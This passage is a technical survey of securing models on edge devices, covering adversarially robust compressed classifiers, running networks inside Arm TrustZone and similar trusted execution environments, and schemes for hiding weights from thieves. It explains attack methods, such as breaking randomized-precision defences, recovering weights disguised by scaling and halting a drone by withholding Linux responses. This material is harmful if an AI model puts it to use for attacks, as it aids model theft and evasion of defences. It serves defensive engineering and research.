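An adversarially trained network can keep real robustness even when its weights are severely rounded. Under the strongest attack in each case, Gupta and Ajanthan's adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 47% robust accuracy at full precision and 39 to 42% with one-bit weights, depending on the quantisation method. One-bit weights need 1.4 MB instead of 45 MB, so losing 5 to 8 points may be worth it on a microcontroller.

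### Ca-PAT for unmanned vehicles

Ca-PAT combines adversarial training and quantisation in one procedure. Li, Fan and colleagues designed it for drones and small robots that run on a single-board computer (*Categorical-Parallel Adversarial Defense for Perception Models on Single-Board Embedded Unmanned Vehicles*, 2024). They trained a WideResNet for 100 epochs on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card.

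The table gives their scores, where higher is better. The ensemble attack combines a PGD variant with two other methods.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Ensemble, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| TRADES | 23.1 | 13.7 | 9.4 | 17.3 |
| Salman | 21.7 | 20.1 | 12.2 | 16.4 |
| Ca-PAT | 22.3 | 19.1 | 17.1 | 16.8 |

Ca-PAT was the most robust to long PGD attacks, while TRADES was slightly better against the ensemble. But the ensemble result for TRADES is suspicious, because a combination of strong attacks should not do much less damage than PGD alone. An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, so the relevant score for each method is the lower of its two 100-step results. By that measure, Ca-PAT scores 16.8, Salman 12.2 and TRADES 9.4.

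Without an attack, Ca-PAT's score of 22.3 is almost a third below that of ordinary training.

### Switching precision at random

An attack built for a network at one numerical precision often fails at another. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses this in a defence called random precision switch. During adversarial training, the method picks a random number of bits for each step, builds the attack at that precision and updates the weights. It also keeps separate normalisation settings for each precision. On the device, the network rounds its weights and activations to a random precision between 4 and 16 bits for each input.

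On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, from 51.2% to 65.2% against 20-step PGD, while clean accuracy stayed at 82%. Robust accuracy fell to 60.1% when Fu and colleagues used an adaptive attack they had designed, which uses the average output of all the precisions.

The standard AutoAttack lowered the defence's robust accuracy further, to 54.6%, compared with 47.2% for the same network with ordinary adversarial training. An adaptive attack should be at least as strong as a general one, so the adaptive attack used here was too weak. The defence's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 54.6%, and its gain over ordinary adversarial training is about 7 points instead of 14.

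Averaging probably weakens attacks on defences that pick one of several networks at random. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that an attack on the networks' average can miss adversarial examples. Suppose one network fails if the input moves 0.8 units to the right, another fails if it moves 0.8 units up, and the attacker may move it 1 unit in total. The averaged attack moves the input diagonally, about 0.71 units right and 0.71 units up, and fools neither network. Moving it 1 unit to the right fools the first network, so the defence fails half the time.

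Their own attack goes through the networks one by one and keeps a change only if it does not raise the average accuracy. Against a random pair of ResNet-20s, it cut robust accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network. With three equally likely networks, robust accuracy fell from 43.4% to 14.9%. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later strengthened the attack for equally likely networks.

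Dbouk and Shanbhag did not test random precision, which should be harder to break than their three networks. A single altered image cannot do more damage to a random mixture than separate attacks, each tailored to one member, would do on average. Each of the three networks failed completely against an attack tailored to it, so this limit guaranteed their mixture no robustness. Random precision starts from an adversarially trained network, so each precision has some robustness of its own, although Fu and colleagues found that it drops at low precision. The true robust accuracy of random precision lies between its average accuracy under attacks tailored to each precision and 54.6%.

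Random precision also needs suitable hardware. Fu and colleagues designed a chip for it and simulated its speed and energy use. The device has to store the weights at the highest precision it uses, so 11 million weights take 22 MB at 16 bits. On their chip, 16-bit calculations need several passes through the arithmetic units, so images processed at 16 bits take longer, and a car still has to meet its deadline for them. A drone with a low battery could restrict the choice to 4 to 8 bits, which saves energy but loses some robustness.

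### Comparing the methods

All the figures in the table are for CIFAR-10. In all but the last two rows, the memory column assumes one byte per weight, but the accuracy was measured without rounding the weights to one byte. A dash means the comparison did not include clean accuracy.

| Method and network | Extra work in training | Memory for weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
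| Squeeze training, WideResNet-34-10 | Attack in every step | 46 MB | 84.8% | 54.3% | AutoAttack |
| Squeeze training, MobileNet-V2 | Attack in every step | 2.3 MB | 80.1% | 47.1% | AutoAttack |
| CGARD, ResNet-18 | Teacher; attack uses both networks | 11 MB | 83.0% | 52.5% | AutoAttack |
| CGARD, MobileNet-V2 | Teacher; attack uses both networks | 2.3 MB | 82.2% | 50.9% | AutoAttack |
| FERD, MobileNet-V2 | Teacher and image generator | 2.3 MB | 78.0% | 38.0% | AutoAttack |
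| AdaGAT, WideResNet-34-10 | Small guide network | 46 MB | – | 53.9% | AutoAttack |
| One-bit weights, ResNet-18 | Attack in every step | 1.4 MB | – | 42.1% | Improved PGD |
| Random precision, PreActResNet-18 | Attack at a random precision | 22 MB | 82.2% | 54.6% at most | AutoAttack |

Only random precision adds a step at inference. With the other methods, inference takes just as long as running the network itself, and a smaller student network usually runs faster.

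A distilled MobileNet-V2 looks like the best choice for a microcontroller when the training data are available. The developer still has to quantise it to 8 bits and repeat the attacks on the quantised version. A Jetson has enough memory for a larger network, so the developer can often deploy the teacher without compressing it.

There is much less evidence for detectors. The CIFAR-10 figures are for classifiers of 32-by-32-pixel images under faint noise, not detectors looking for stop signs with patches on them. In the closest test on real boards, Wang, Wang and colleagues ran small adversarially trained YOLO detectors on two Jetsons, but they had trained the detectors against attacks that slow detection. A carmaker could try to distil a large detector trained with PBCAT, which resists patches and patterned clothes, into one the size of YOLO-small. The smaller detector would have to copy box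 positions as well as class probabilities, and the CIFAR-10 results give little idea of how much robustness it would keep.

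## What it costs to run a whole model in a trusted execution environment

Compressing a robust network to fit on a microcontroller also makes it easier to protect from theft, because TEEs, like microcontrollers, have little memory. The 50-fold slowdown that Zhang and colleagues cite is a harder objection to running a whole model in a TEE than limited memory. Recent work on Arm TrustZone suggests that most of the slowdown comes from running the model without an accelerator and that software can often avoid this.

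### How TrustZone divides a processor

A processor core with TrustZone is always in either a secure or a non-secure state. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardware that keeps the two apart. A memory filter protects eight regions, each a single unbroken block, from non-secure software. A second filter marks every device, such as a camera or an accelerator, as secure or non-secure and blocks non-secure software from controlling the secure devices.

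Linux and ordinary programs run in the normal world. The secure world has a small operating system of its own, such as the open-source OP-TEE, which runs programs known as trusted applications. Classifying a camera image in the secure world takes five steps:

1. When the device starts, its firmware reserves a block of memory for the secure world, the carve-out.
2. A program in the normal world puts the image in memory that both worlds can read.
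3. Linux issues a secure monitor call, a special processor instruction. The monitor, the most privileged software on the chip, saves the state of the normal world and switches the core to the secure state.
4. The trusted application reads the image and runs the model, keeping the intermediate results in the carve-out.
5. The application writes its answer to the shared memory, and the monitor switches the core back.

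Manufacturers usually fix the size of the memory reserved for the TEE in advance, because finding a large unbroken block in a running system is slow. They also keep it small, since Linux cannot use it. A few megabytes are plenty for encryption keys. Habeeb and Chen (2026) observe in *Ringmaster* that TEEs in deployed drones, vehicles and similar machines seem to do little besides secure boot and cryptography.

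The accelerator usually belongs to the normal world, where many programs need it, and moving it to the secure world and back is slow with standard software. On a Rockchip processor, Wang, Shi and colleagues needed 32 ms to detach the neural processing unit (NPU) from one driver and attach it to another, mainly because the driver has to set up the device again. The driver and the parts of Linux it depends on also contain more than 60,000 lines of code. The secure operating system the researchers used has 17,000, so adding the full driver would more than quadruple the code that must be free of exploitable bugs.

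TrustZone also leaves memory unencrypted, so a thief who can read a stolen drone's memory chips directly may recover the weights. Some chips, such as the one in the Raspberry Pi 4B, have the two processor states but lack the memory filter. Habeeb and Chen had to isolate memory on the Pi with page tables instead.

### TrustZone on a microcontroller

Arm's microcontroller cores have a different version of TrustZone, with the same two worlds but no monitor. A program enters the secure world by calling one of a few approved entry points, which takes little longer than an ordinary function call. If the chip has no accelerator, the model runs on the same core in either world, so moving it into the secure world hardly slows it down.

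Memory is the main obstacle. A chip with a few hundred kilobytes in total may have only tens of kilobytes to spare for the secure world. If the secure world has 64 KB, the distilled MobileNet-V2 from the previous section, at 2.3 MB, would be about 36 times too large. A network with 30,000 one-byte weights would fit, along with a small greyscale image and some intermediate results. That can be enough to recognise a few spoken commands or detect an unusual vibration, but not to find pedestrians in a street scene.

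A developer could keep encrypted weights in the chip's permanent storage and decrypt one layer at a time. This allows a model with more weights, but each layer's activations still have to fit in secure memory, and decrypting the weights uses energy for every input.

### A vision transformer inside the TEE

TEE-X, the system from Wilson and colleagues, runs a whole vision transformer in TrustZone on a Jetson AGX Xavier. The main test model is DeiT-Small, which has about 22 million weights and classifies CIFAR-10 images. The model runs on one of the board's eight processor cores instead of the GPU. A straightforward implementation took 4.43 seconds per image.

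One of the two ways TEE-X speeds this up is vectorisation, which means doing several calculations with one instruction. The processor's vector registers hold four 32-bit numbers each, and a single instruction can multiply and add all four. The code also works on four registers in turn, so the processor doesn't have to wait for one result before starting the next calculation. OP-TEE needs an extra build option for vectorisation because it has to save the vector registers whenever it switches tasks.

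The other is compression. A layer that turns n inputs into m outputs has a weight matrix of n × m numbers. TEE-X replaces it with a product of two narrower matrices:

W (n × m) ≈ A (n × h) · B (h × m)

The number of multiplications per input vector falls from n · m to h · (n + m). For a DeiT-Small layer with 384 inputs and 1,536 outputs, setting h = 154 cuts the number roughly in half, from 589,824 to 295,680.

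Some layers tolerate this better than others. Wilson and colleagues measure each layer's sensitivity by adding random noise to that layer alone and recording how much accuracy the model loses. They sort the layers into three groups by sensitivity and give the more sensitive groups a larger h. At the strongest compression they tested, this gave 94.6% accuracy, compared with 91.3% when every layer had the same h. They then train the compressed model to imitate the original and store most of its weights in 4 bits.

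| Version of DeiT-Small | Time per image | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| In the TEE, unmodified | 4.43 s | 97.29% |
| In the TEE, vectorised | 1.80 s | 97.29% |
| In the TEE, compressed | 1.77 s | 96.48% |
| In the TEE, vectorised and compressed | 1.08 s | 96.48% |
| On the GPU, unprotected | 1.02 s | 97.29% |

Compression reduced the model from 82.7 to 3.5 MB. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 32 made it eight times smaller, and using narrower matrices, some of them shared by several layers, made it about three times smaller again. The compressed model used at most 21.9 MB of secure memory, while the original used 155 MB on the GPU. Reserving a few tens of megabytes of secure memory is therefore enough for a model of this kind.

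The loss of accuracy is larger on a harder task. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, DeiT-Small's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.4% at 4.6 MB. Conventional compression did much worse, with 71.9% for 2-bit weights and 60.5% for pruning, even though both models were larger.

Wilson and colleagues report two different times for the vectorised but uncompressed model. It takes 1.80 seconds in the breakdown of TEE-X's components but 3.13 seconds in the comparison with rival methods, which they say they also vectorised. Compression makes the vectorised model either 1.7 or 2.9 times as fast, depending on which time is correct.

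Further compression would save little time. Wilson and colleagues report an average of 58 ms for each of DeiT-Small's twelve layers, or 0.70 seconds for all of them. The remaining 0.38 seconds may go to the uncompressed first and last stages and to moving data between the worlds. When they cut the computing budget from 0.5 to 0.2 of the original, the layers became faster but this remainder stayed the same, so the total fell only from 1.08 to 0.96 seconds.

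The way TEE-X loads its weights may also weaken the protection. The normal-world program reads the weights into shared memory in what Wilson and colleagues call encoded form, and the trusted application reads them from there. If "encoded" only means compressed, an intruder who controls Linux can copy the file and work out the format. Encrypting the weights would fix this and add very little delay. Wang, Shi and colleagues decrypted 8 GB of weights in 0.9 seconds on a comparable board. At that rate, decrypting 3.5 MB would add less than a millisecond each time the model starts.

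### Does TEE-X match a GPU?

Wilson and colleagues describe 1.08 seconds as on a par with the GPU, which took a surprisingly slow 1.02 seconds to run the original model. *TRT-ViT* (2022), which compares the speed of many vision models, lists DeiT-Small at 4.6 billion operations per image. The Xavier's GPU has 512 cores running at up to 1.4 GHz, so it can do about 700 billion multiply-and-add operations a second. At 1.02 seconds per image, it used less than 1% of that capacity.

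Other measurements also suggest that a well-configured GPU would be much faster. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured 0.095 seconds for a vision transformer on the GPU of a Jetson Orin. In *Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU* (2026), a vision transformer for driving scenes processed 48 images a second, or 0.021 seconds each, on the separate deep-learning accelerator of a Jetson AGX Orin. The Orin is newer than the Xavier and the models differ, so neither figure is an exact substitute for the missing baseline, but the hardware differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 10 to 50.

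The choice of baseline sets λ, so it changes the overhead completely:

| Assumed λ | Unmodified model in the TEE | Vectorised | Vectorised and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 s (Wilson and colleagues, Xavier GPU) | 4.3λ | 1.8λ | 1.1λ |
| 0.095 s (Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Orin GPU) | 47λ | 19λ | 11λ |
| 0.021 s (Orin deep-learning accelerator) | 211λ | 86λ | 51λ |

With the middle baseline, the unmodified model takes 47λ, close to the factor of 50 that Zhang and colleagues give. On that baseline, TEE-X would have reduced the overhead to about a quarter of its original size, which is useful but still leaves it much slower than a GPU. Wilson and colleagues also expect the GPU's speed advantage to grow when it processes several images at once, as it would in a car with many cameras.

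The absolute time of 1.08 seconds is too long for a driving computer, where the usual perception deadline is 100 ms. A car at 40 km/h travels 12 metres in that time. Even if using all eight processor cores made the layers run eight times as fast, they would take 0.09 seconds, and the other 0.38 seconds would still miss the deadline unless that time also fell. This would also leave no cores for anything else.

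TEE-X is fast enough for tasks that can tolerate a short delay. A smart lock can take a second to recognise its owner, and a wildlife camera could wait four seconds for the unmodified model. Whole-model protection is already practical for these devices if the board has enough secure memory, despite claims to the contrary.

### Language models and the accelerator

Running a language model in TrustZone is harder because the model is hundreds of times larger than DeiT-Small. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested four models on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 GB of memory and a 6 TOPS NPU. The largest, Llama-3-8B, has 7.9 GB of 8-bit weights. Permanently reserving that much memory for the secure world would leave other programs only about half of the board's memory.

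The alternative is to enlarge the secure memory when someone asks the model a question. A simple implementation of this delays the answer by 11.6 seconds. Starting the software takes 2.3 seconds, clearing an unbroken 8 GB block of memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, and decryption takes 0.9 seconds. Reading the model file from storage accounts for most of the rest. The processor then takes 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so the user waits nearly three minutes for the first word of the answer. The NPU processes the prompt 12.5 times as fast.

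TZ-LLM removes most of the delay by overlapping these steps. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can compute the first layer while it decrypts the second and loads the third. The secure region grows at one end as layers load and shrinks from the same end after the answer, so it stays in one block. If memory is plentiful, the first layers stay loaded so the next answer can start at once.

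To use the NPU, TZ-LLM splits the driver. The large Linux driver still manages power and decides whose turn it is, but a secure driver of about 1,000 lines starts the protected jobs. It takes over the NPU in this order:

1. Block the normal world from the NPU's controls and redirect its completion signals to the secure world.
2. Wait until any job from the normal world has finished.
3. Give the NPU access to the secure memory that the job needs.
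4. Check that the job is genuine and next in line, then run it.
5. Withdraw the access and return the NPU to Linux.

If steps 2 and 3 were the other way round, an attacker's unfinished job could read the weights.

TZ-LLM cut the time to first token by 76% to 91% on realistic tasks compared with the obvious approach. Compared with an unprotected model that also has to load from storage, it was 5% to 28% slower to start and 1% to 5% slower at producing the rest of the answer. The gap was larger when the unprotected model was already in memory, and TZ-LLM's overhead reached 8.5 times on short prompts, where loading takes most of the time. A dashboard assistant that answers brief commands would therefore need to keep much of its model in secure memory.

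*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for an unbroken block of memory by adding a small hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Linux that controls which memory Linux can reach. The hypervisor works on individual pages, the small units in which processors manage memory, so it can hide 8 GB of scattered pages without moving anything. This took 0.57 seconds on the test board, while clearing an unbroken block took 6.44 seconds.

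FlexServe also keeps the normal NPU driver instead of adding a second one. While a protected job runs, the hypervisor hides the driver and the NPU's controls from the rest of Linux. Switching the NPU between normal and protected modes takes 0.21 ms.

Wang, Shi and colleagues had considered hiding memory this way and rejected it. In their tests, the extra address translation slowed ordinary programs by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. The method also didn't block devices that can access memory without going through the processor. FlexServe blocks them by controlling their page tables too, and limits the slowdown by switching the protection off when nobody is using the model. Switching it back on takes about 3 ms, including a check that nobody has tampered with the hypervisor in the meantime.

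| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Secure memory | One block that grows and shrinks | Any pages |
| Time to secure 8 GB | Up to 4.2 s, partly hidden behind other work | 0.57 s |
| Slower text generation than without protection | 1.3–4.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Effect on other programs | Up to 6.7% slower while the model reads a prompt | 2.8% slower on average |

Wu, Chen and colleagues report that their system produces its first token 10 times as fast as the obvious approach and 2.4 times as fast as an improved version with overlapping and a secure NPU. The improved version resembles TZ-LLM but is their own reconstruction, so the 2.4 figure does not directly compare their system with TZ-LLM.

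Both teams built their systems for phones, but the results matter more for cameras and cars. A detector the size of YOLO-small needs only 7.2 MB for its weights, so it can stay in the carve-out without any need to reclaim memory. The remaining overhead is the time taken to switch the accelerator. If a detector with a λ of 15 ms needed one switch into the secure world and one out again for every image, FlexServe's 0.21 ms per switch would add 0.42 ms, for a total of 1.03λ. The slow method, at 32 ms per switch, would bring the total to 5.3λ, still below the 6.7λ that fits within 100 ms.

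These estimates combine figures from different boards, and neither team ran a detector inside the secure world. In the closest test, Wang, Shi and colleagues ran YOLOv5 in the normal world while a protected language model shared the NPU. Sharing across the two worlds slowed the vision models by at most 3.8% more than sharing within the normal world did. The factor of 50 therefore seems to apply to a TEE without an accelerator, and a TEE with one could be fast enough for driving.

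The harder problem is getting the accelerator, an NPU, to work inside the trusted execution environment. The manufacturer's software for the NPU is closed, and Wu, Chen and colleagues could not adapt it. They relied instead on a volunteer project that had reverse-engineered how to control the chip. A carmaker is unlikely to build a safety system on a volunteer project's work, so it would need the chip manufacturer's help.

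### Files, networks and a drone that keeps flying

A model also has to receive inputs and deliver results, but the secure world usually has no file system or network software, because adding them would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. A trusted application can send Linux a request to read a file or send a message, but the usual kind of request blocks the application until Linux responds. An intruder who controls Linux could therefore halt a drone's flight planner in mid-flight by withholding the response.

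Habeeb and Chen's system, Ringmaster, lets a trusted application keep working while it waits for the result of a request. It uses io_uring, a Linux feature with two queues in shared memory. The application puts a request in one queue and checks the other from time to time for the result. A timer that Linux cannot disable regularly returns control to the secure operating system, which gives each trusted application its guaranteed share of processor time.

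Requests to Linux suit work that can wait, such as saving flight logs or receiving new destinations. The secure world controls the critical devices itself. On the test drone, these were the serial line to the autopilot and a lidar that detected obstacles. Without protection, any program on the drone's main computer could command the autopilot to switch off the motors. An attacker who stopped the route planner could also send the drone towards an obstacle. With Ringmaster, the drone avoided the obstacle even when the researchers crashed Linux.

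Running programs in the secure world added little overhead. They moved data at 97% to 100% of the speed of ordinary programs, and file transfers reached nearly 1 GiB a second on a Raspberry Pi 4B. Individual requests took at least a few hundred nanoseconds longer. The secure operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million in Linux.

These speeds help answer an objection in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a review of large models in cars. The review warns that moving camera and lidar data into a TEE could make a car miss its deadlines, and points out that existing TEE prototypes for vehicles mostly handle small data streams such as GPS. A 640 by 640 colour camera at 30 images a second produces 37 MB a second, about 3% of the rate Ringmaster reached on a cheap board. An uncompressed 8-megapixel camera produces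 about 750 MB a second, which would use most of that rate. A car with eight such cameras needs a faster path, such as letting the cameras write directly into secure memory.

Letting the secure world control the cameras would also prevent an intruder from replacing the images. If Linux delivers them, an intruder can substitute old or invented ones, and the protected model's output will be useless even though it classifies them correctly. Encryption between a remote sender and the TEE prevents this for network messages, but a camera attached to the board usually sends its images unencrypted.

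Ringmaster's small overhead was measured in tests of data transfer and ordinary programs, and the drone's planner used lidar instead of a neural network for camera images. Ringmaster also requires changes to Linux, and someone has to maintain those changes as Linux develops.

### Will newer hardware remove the limits?

Wu, Cheng and colleagues also object that the GPUs in today's autonomous-driving computers lack TEE functions, citing the RTX A5000 in one commercial computer. GPUs that have these functions, such as NVIDIA's Hopper generation, cost far more.

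The H100, a Hopper GPU for data centres, can extend a TEE to its own memory and calculations. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents, contrasts this with TEEs that cover only the main processor, where data lose their protection once they reach the GPU's memory. With an H100, a whole model can run at GPU speed inside the protected area, but some versions of the card draw up to 700 W, twice as much as the entire DRIVE AGX Thor kit.

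The main development for embedded chips is Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), part of the Armv9-A generation of processors. CCA keeps the normal and secure worlds and adds a realm world for protected virtual machines and a root world for the monitor that separates the other three. Hardware tracks which world each small unit of memory belongs to, so a realm can grow without needing one contiguous block. This would give a chip much of what FlexServe does in software.

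The first version of CCA protects work on the main processor. Connecting an accelerator to a realm requires a later extension for devices, and the accelerator must also support this connection.

The processor cores limit which boards can have CCA at all:

| Board | Processor cores | Is CCA possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Xavier | Armv8.2 | No |
| Jetson Orin family | Cortex-A78AE (Armv8.2) | No |
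| Orange Pi 5 Plus | Cortex-A76 and A55 (Armv8.2) | No |
| DRIVE AGX Thor and Jetson Thor | Neoverse V3AE (Armv9.2) | Only if the rest of the chip and its firmware support it |

CCA is optional even in Armv9, so a new processor core may not have it. A carmaker that wants CCA has to specify both it and support for the accelerator when choosing the chip. Phones are no further ahead than cars, since Wang, Shi and colleagues found no mobile devices with hardware for confidential virtual machines in 2026.

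Existing Armv8 chips can use a hypervisor to run protected virtual machines without CCA. Android already offers these machines, and the research system ASGARD gives a protected virtual machine direct access to the accelerator. Wu, Chen and colleagues object that each virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system and slows the device even when the model is idle. The idle slowdown hardly matters in a car that runs its detector continuously, and a computer with 64 GB of memory has room for another small operating system.

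Cars already on the road would need new computers to get CCA. An update could in principle add software such as FlexServe or a protected virtual machine, if the chip manufacturer adapts the accelerator's driver and the firmware still allows changes at that level.

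## Protecting part of a model, or disguising the rest

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASGARD* that existing whole-model designs for TrustZone either use only the main processor or require large changes to closed-source software. A developer who can accept neither has to run part of the calculation outside the TEE. Wilson and colleagues argue that doing so always helps a thief. How much it helps depends on what the developer wants to keep secret and how they divide the model.

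### One hidden layer

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) runs a network's first layers in the normal world and its last layers in TrustZone's secure world. The last layers arrive encrypted, and only the secure world has the key. The tests used a HiKey 960, a development board with a phone processor and about 16 MB of secure memory.

DarkneTZ defends against membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, an attacker might want to know whether a hospital trained its model on a certain patient's scan. The output layer reveals the most, because a model tends to respond differently to examples it was trained on. With only that layer in the TEE, the attack did no better than random guessing.

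Hiding the output layer added about 3% to processor time and power during inference. The increase was below 2% for six larger networks trained on ImageNet. When the trusted execution environment held as many layers as its memory allowed, a single inference took up to ten times as long. Mo and colleagues attribute much of this increase to starting the trusted application and reserving its memory, so a camera that keeps the application loaded would incur that delay only once. The overhead of "up to 10%" in the paper's abstract applies to training.

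All these figures compare the TEE with the board's main processor. If a GPU ran the layers outside the TEE ten times as fast, the same extra milliseconds would add about 30% to the running time instead of 3%.

DarkneTZ does little against theft. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the last layer has about 5,000 of the 11 million weights, or 0.05%. A thief can copy the rest and train a new last layer. Mo and colleagues note that a network's early layers learn general features, which transfer well to new tasks.

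Splitting a model also creates an interface that other programs can reach. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *MATEE* that TrustZone's secure world cannot reliably identify which normal-world program sent a request, so a malicious app can forge an identifier and access data that another app has stored in the TEE. MATEE signs each identifier with the app's identity, which slowed the tested programs, including DarkneTZ, by an average of 2.19%. It relies on Linux to supply the identity, so it stops a malicious app but not an intruder who controls the operating system.

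On microcontrollers, a split model still needs inference software inside the secure world. According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), fine-grained splits stall each time execution crosses between the secure and normal worlds.

### Borrowing the GPU without trusting it

Slalom takes a different approach, designed for Intel's SGX, a TEE for laptop and server processors. It keeps the cheap steps of each layer in the TEE and sends the expensive matrix multiplications to a GPU outside. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes how this works for a layer that turns an input X into an output Y = XW, where W holds the weights:

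1. The TEE adds a random matrix R to the input and sends X + R to the GPU.
2. The GPU returns (X + R)W, which equals XW + RW.
3. The TEE subtracts RW, which it has computed beforehand, and obtains XW.
4. The TEE checks the result with Freivalds' algorithm.

With single numbers instead of matrices, let X = 5, W = 3 and R = 37. The GPU receives 42 and returns 126. The TEE subtracts 37 × 3 = 111 and gets 15, the right answer.

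Freivalds' algorithm multiplies both sides of Y = XW by a random vector s and tests whether Ys equals X(Ws). The TEE can compute Ws in advance. For the DeiT-Small layer in the previous section, the check then takes 1,920 multiplications per input vector, compared with 589,824 to recompute XW. A wrong result passes only if s cancels the error, which is very unlikely.

Nobody can work out the input from the number 42, but the GPU has to hold W = 3 unmasked. Slalom therefore hides the user's data and detects tampering but leaves every weight readable. That suits a cloud service whose customers distrust the server. On an edge device, the owner may be the one trying to steal the weights, which is why Mo and colleagues reject Slalom and similar designs.

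Slalom is also slow. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a 14-fold slowdown for ResNet-18. At that rate, the detector on the Jetson AGX Xavier, with a λ of 15 ms, would need 210 ms, twice its limit. Every image also needs a fresh R, and computing RW takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself. A server can prepare these products in quiet periods, but a car has none during a journey because its camera delivers 30 images a second throughout.

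Data centres have less need for this method now that they can use Hopper GPUs, whose TEE mode adds less than 7% overhead to most language-model queries, according to *From Models to Services*.

### The public model in the thief's hands

Hiding more layers than DarkneTZ does may not solve the theft problem, because developers rarely train an image model from scratch. They usually tune a public model on their own data. This changes most weights only slightly, and a thief can download the same public model.

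Suppose a public filter has the weights 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, and tuning changes them to 0.52, −0.18 and 0.11. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.999, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. If the tuned filter is in the TEE, the thief can substitute the public one and correct the small difference with further training. The thief reads the layers outside the TEE directly. This explains the earlier result from Zhang and colleagues, who stole partly shielded models nearly as well as unshielded ones.

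The same weakness affects several systems that disguise the weights outside the TEE. SOTER multiplies them by secret numbers, and the TEE reverses this after the GPU's computation. But multiplying all three weights of the filter by 3 does not change their direction. The similarity is still 0.999, and comparing lengths gives a factor of 3.07, close to the secret 3. ShadowNet uses a more elaborate mixture of scaling and noise on its convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and keeps the non-linear steps in the TEE.

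In *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) measured how much these disguises help. They divided the accuracy of a stolen copy by the accuracy of a copy made from queries alone, so a perfect disguise would score 1. Unprotected models scored 2.60, SOTER 2.25 and ShadowNet 1.95. Replacing only the largest weights with false values scored 2.44. According to Zheng and colleagues, a thief can often find the false values, because they stand out from the smooth distribution of trained weights, and retrain only those.

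### Splitting before training

TEESlice avoids the problem by deciding what will be private before training starts:

1. Take a public model and freeze its weights.
2. Add small private slices beside its layers.
3. Train only the slices on the private data and remove those that contribute little.
4. Put the slices in the TEE and run the public model on the GPU.

A thief who copies everything outside the TEE gets only a model that anyone can download. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this protects models, including language models, as well as running the whole model inside the TEE, which contradicts the premise that everything must run there. Everything private must still be inside, but a developer who plans for this can keep the private part small.

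TEESlice requires a new training procedure and lowers the accuracy of some networks. In a comparison by Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 fell from 95.3% to 93.5% with TEESlice, while VGG16 rose from 90.1% to 91.5%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 lost three percentage points and AlexNet gained more than four.

Data must also cross into the TEE and back for every layer that has a slice. In *SPOILER*, Kang, Choe and colleagues (2026) summarise the choice as partitioning after training, which leaks, or before training, which is slow.

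Using a known public model could also help an attacker fool a car or camera. *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists a group of adversarial attacks that exploit the similarity between a device's model and public ones. An attacker could therefore design a patch on the public part of a TEESlice model, and it might also work against the full model. The slices may change the model's behaviour enough to prevent this, but the fact that they protect against theft doesn't show that they do.

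TensorShield, a 2025 system from Sun and colleagues, chooses what to protect after training, and does so at a finer scale than whole layers. It looks for the critical tensors, the blocks of numbers that would help a thief most, and puts only those in the TEE. It reportedly runs up to 25 times faster than earlier work, but that is the best case, and a developer cannot assume the same speed-up for a particular detector.

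The developer also has to profile each model to find its critical tensors, and probably each device to see where they run fastest. The carmaker in the earlier worked example, with eight detector releases a year and three driving computers, might need 24 profiles a year. This work happens before release, so it adds no computing time on the vehicle. But a tensor that seems safe to expose under today's attacks may help a stronger attack later, when it is already readable on every car sold.

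### Multiplying by a secret matrix

A stronger disguise mixes all the weights of a layer together. The TEE picks random matrices P, A and B that have inverses, and stores the weights outside in the form

W̃ = A⁻¹ · W · B

It masks the input as X̃ = P · X · A. The GPU multiplies the two masked matrices:

X̃ · W̃ = P · X · A · A⁻¹ · W · B = P · (XW) · B

A and its inverse cancel, so the result is the correct output XW, still masked by P and B. The TEE can remove these masks by multiplying by their inverses.

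In the following example, the layer has two inputs and two outputs. A semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The example has only one input vector, so P is a single number, here 1.

| Quantity | Value | Visible outside the TEE? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights W | [2 1; 0 3] | No |
| Masks A and B | [1 1; 0 1] and [1 2; 1 3] | No |
| Masked weights A⁻¹WB | [0 −2; 3 9] | Yes |
| Input X | (4, 1) | Yes, if the thief supplies it |
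| Masked input XA | (4, 5) | Yes |
| Result from the GPU | (15, 37) | Yes |
| Result after removing B | (8, 7) | Only as the final answer |

The unmasked calculation gives the same result: 4 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 8 and 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7. Unlike SOTER's scaling, the masks change the direction of the weights, so a simple comparison with the public model no longer works.

If the next layer's weights are stored as B⁻¹ · W₂ · C, the B⁻¹ cancels the B left over from the first layer. The GPU can then go from layer to layer without returning to the TEE, as long as the steps in between still work correctly on masked values.

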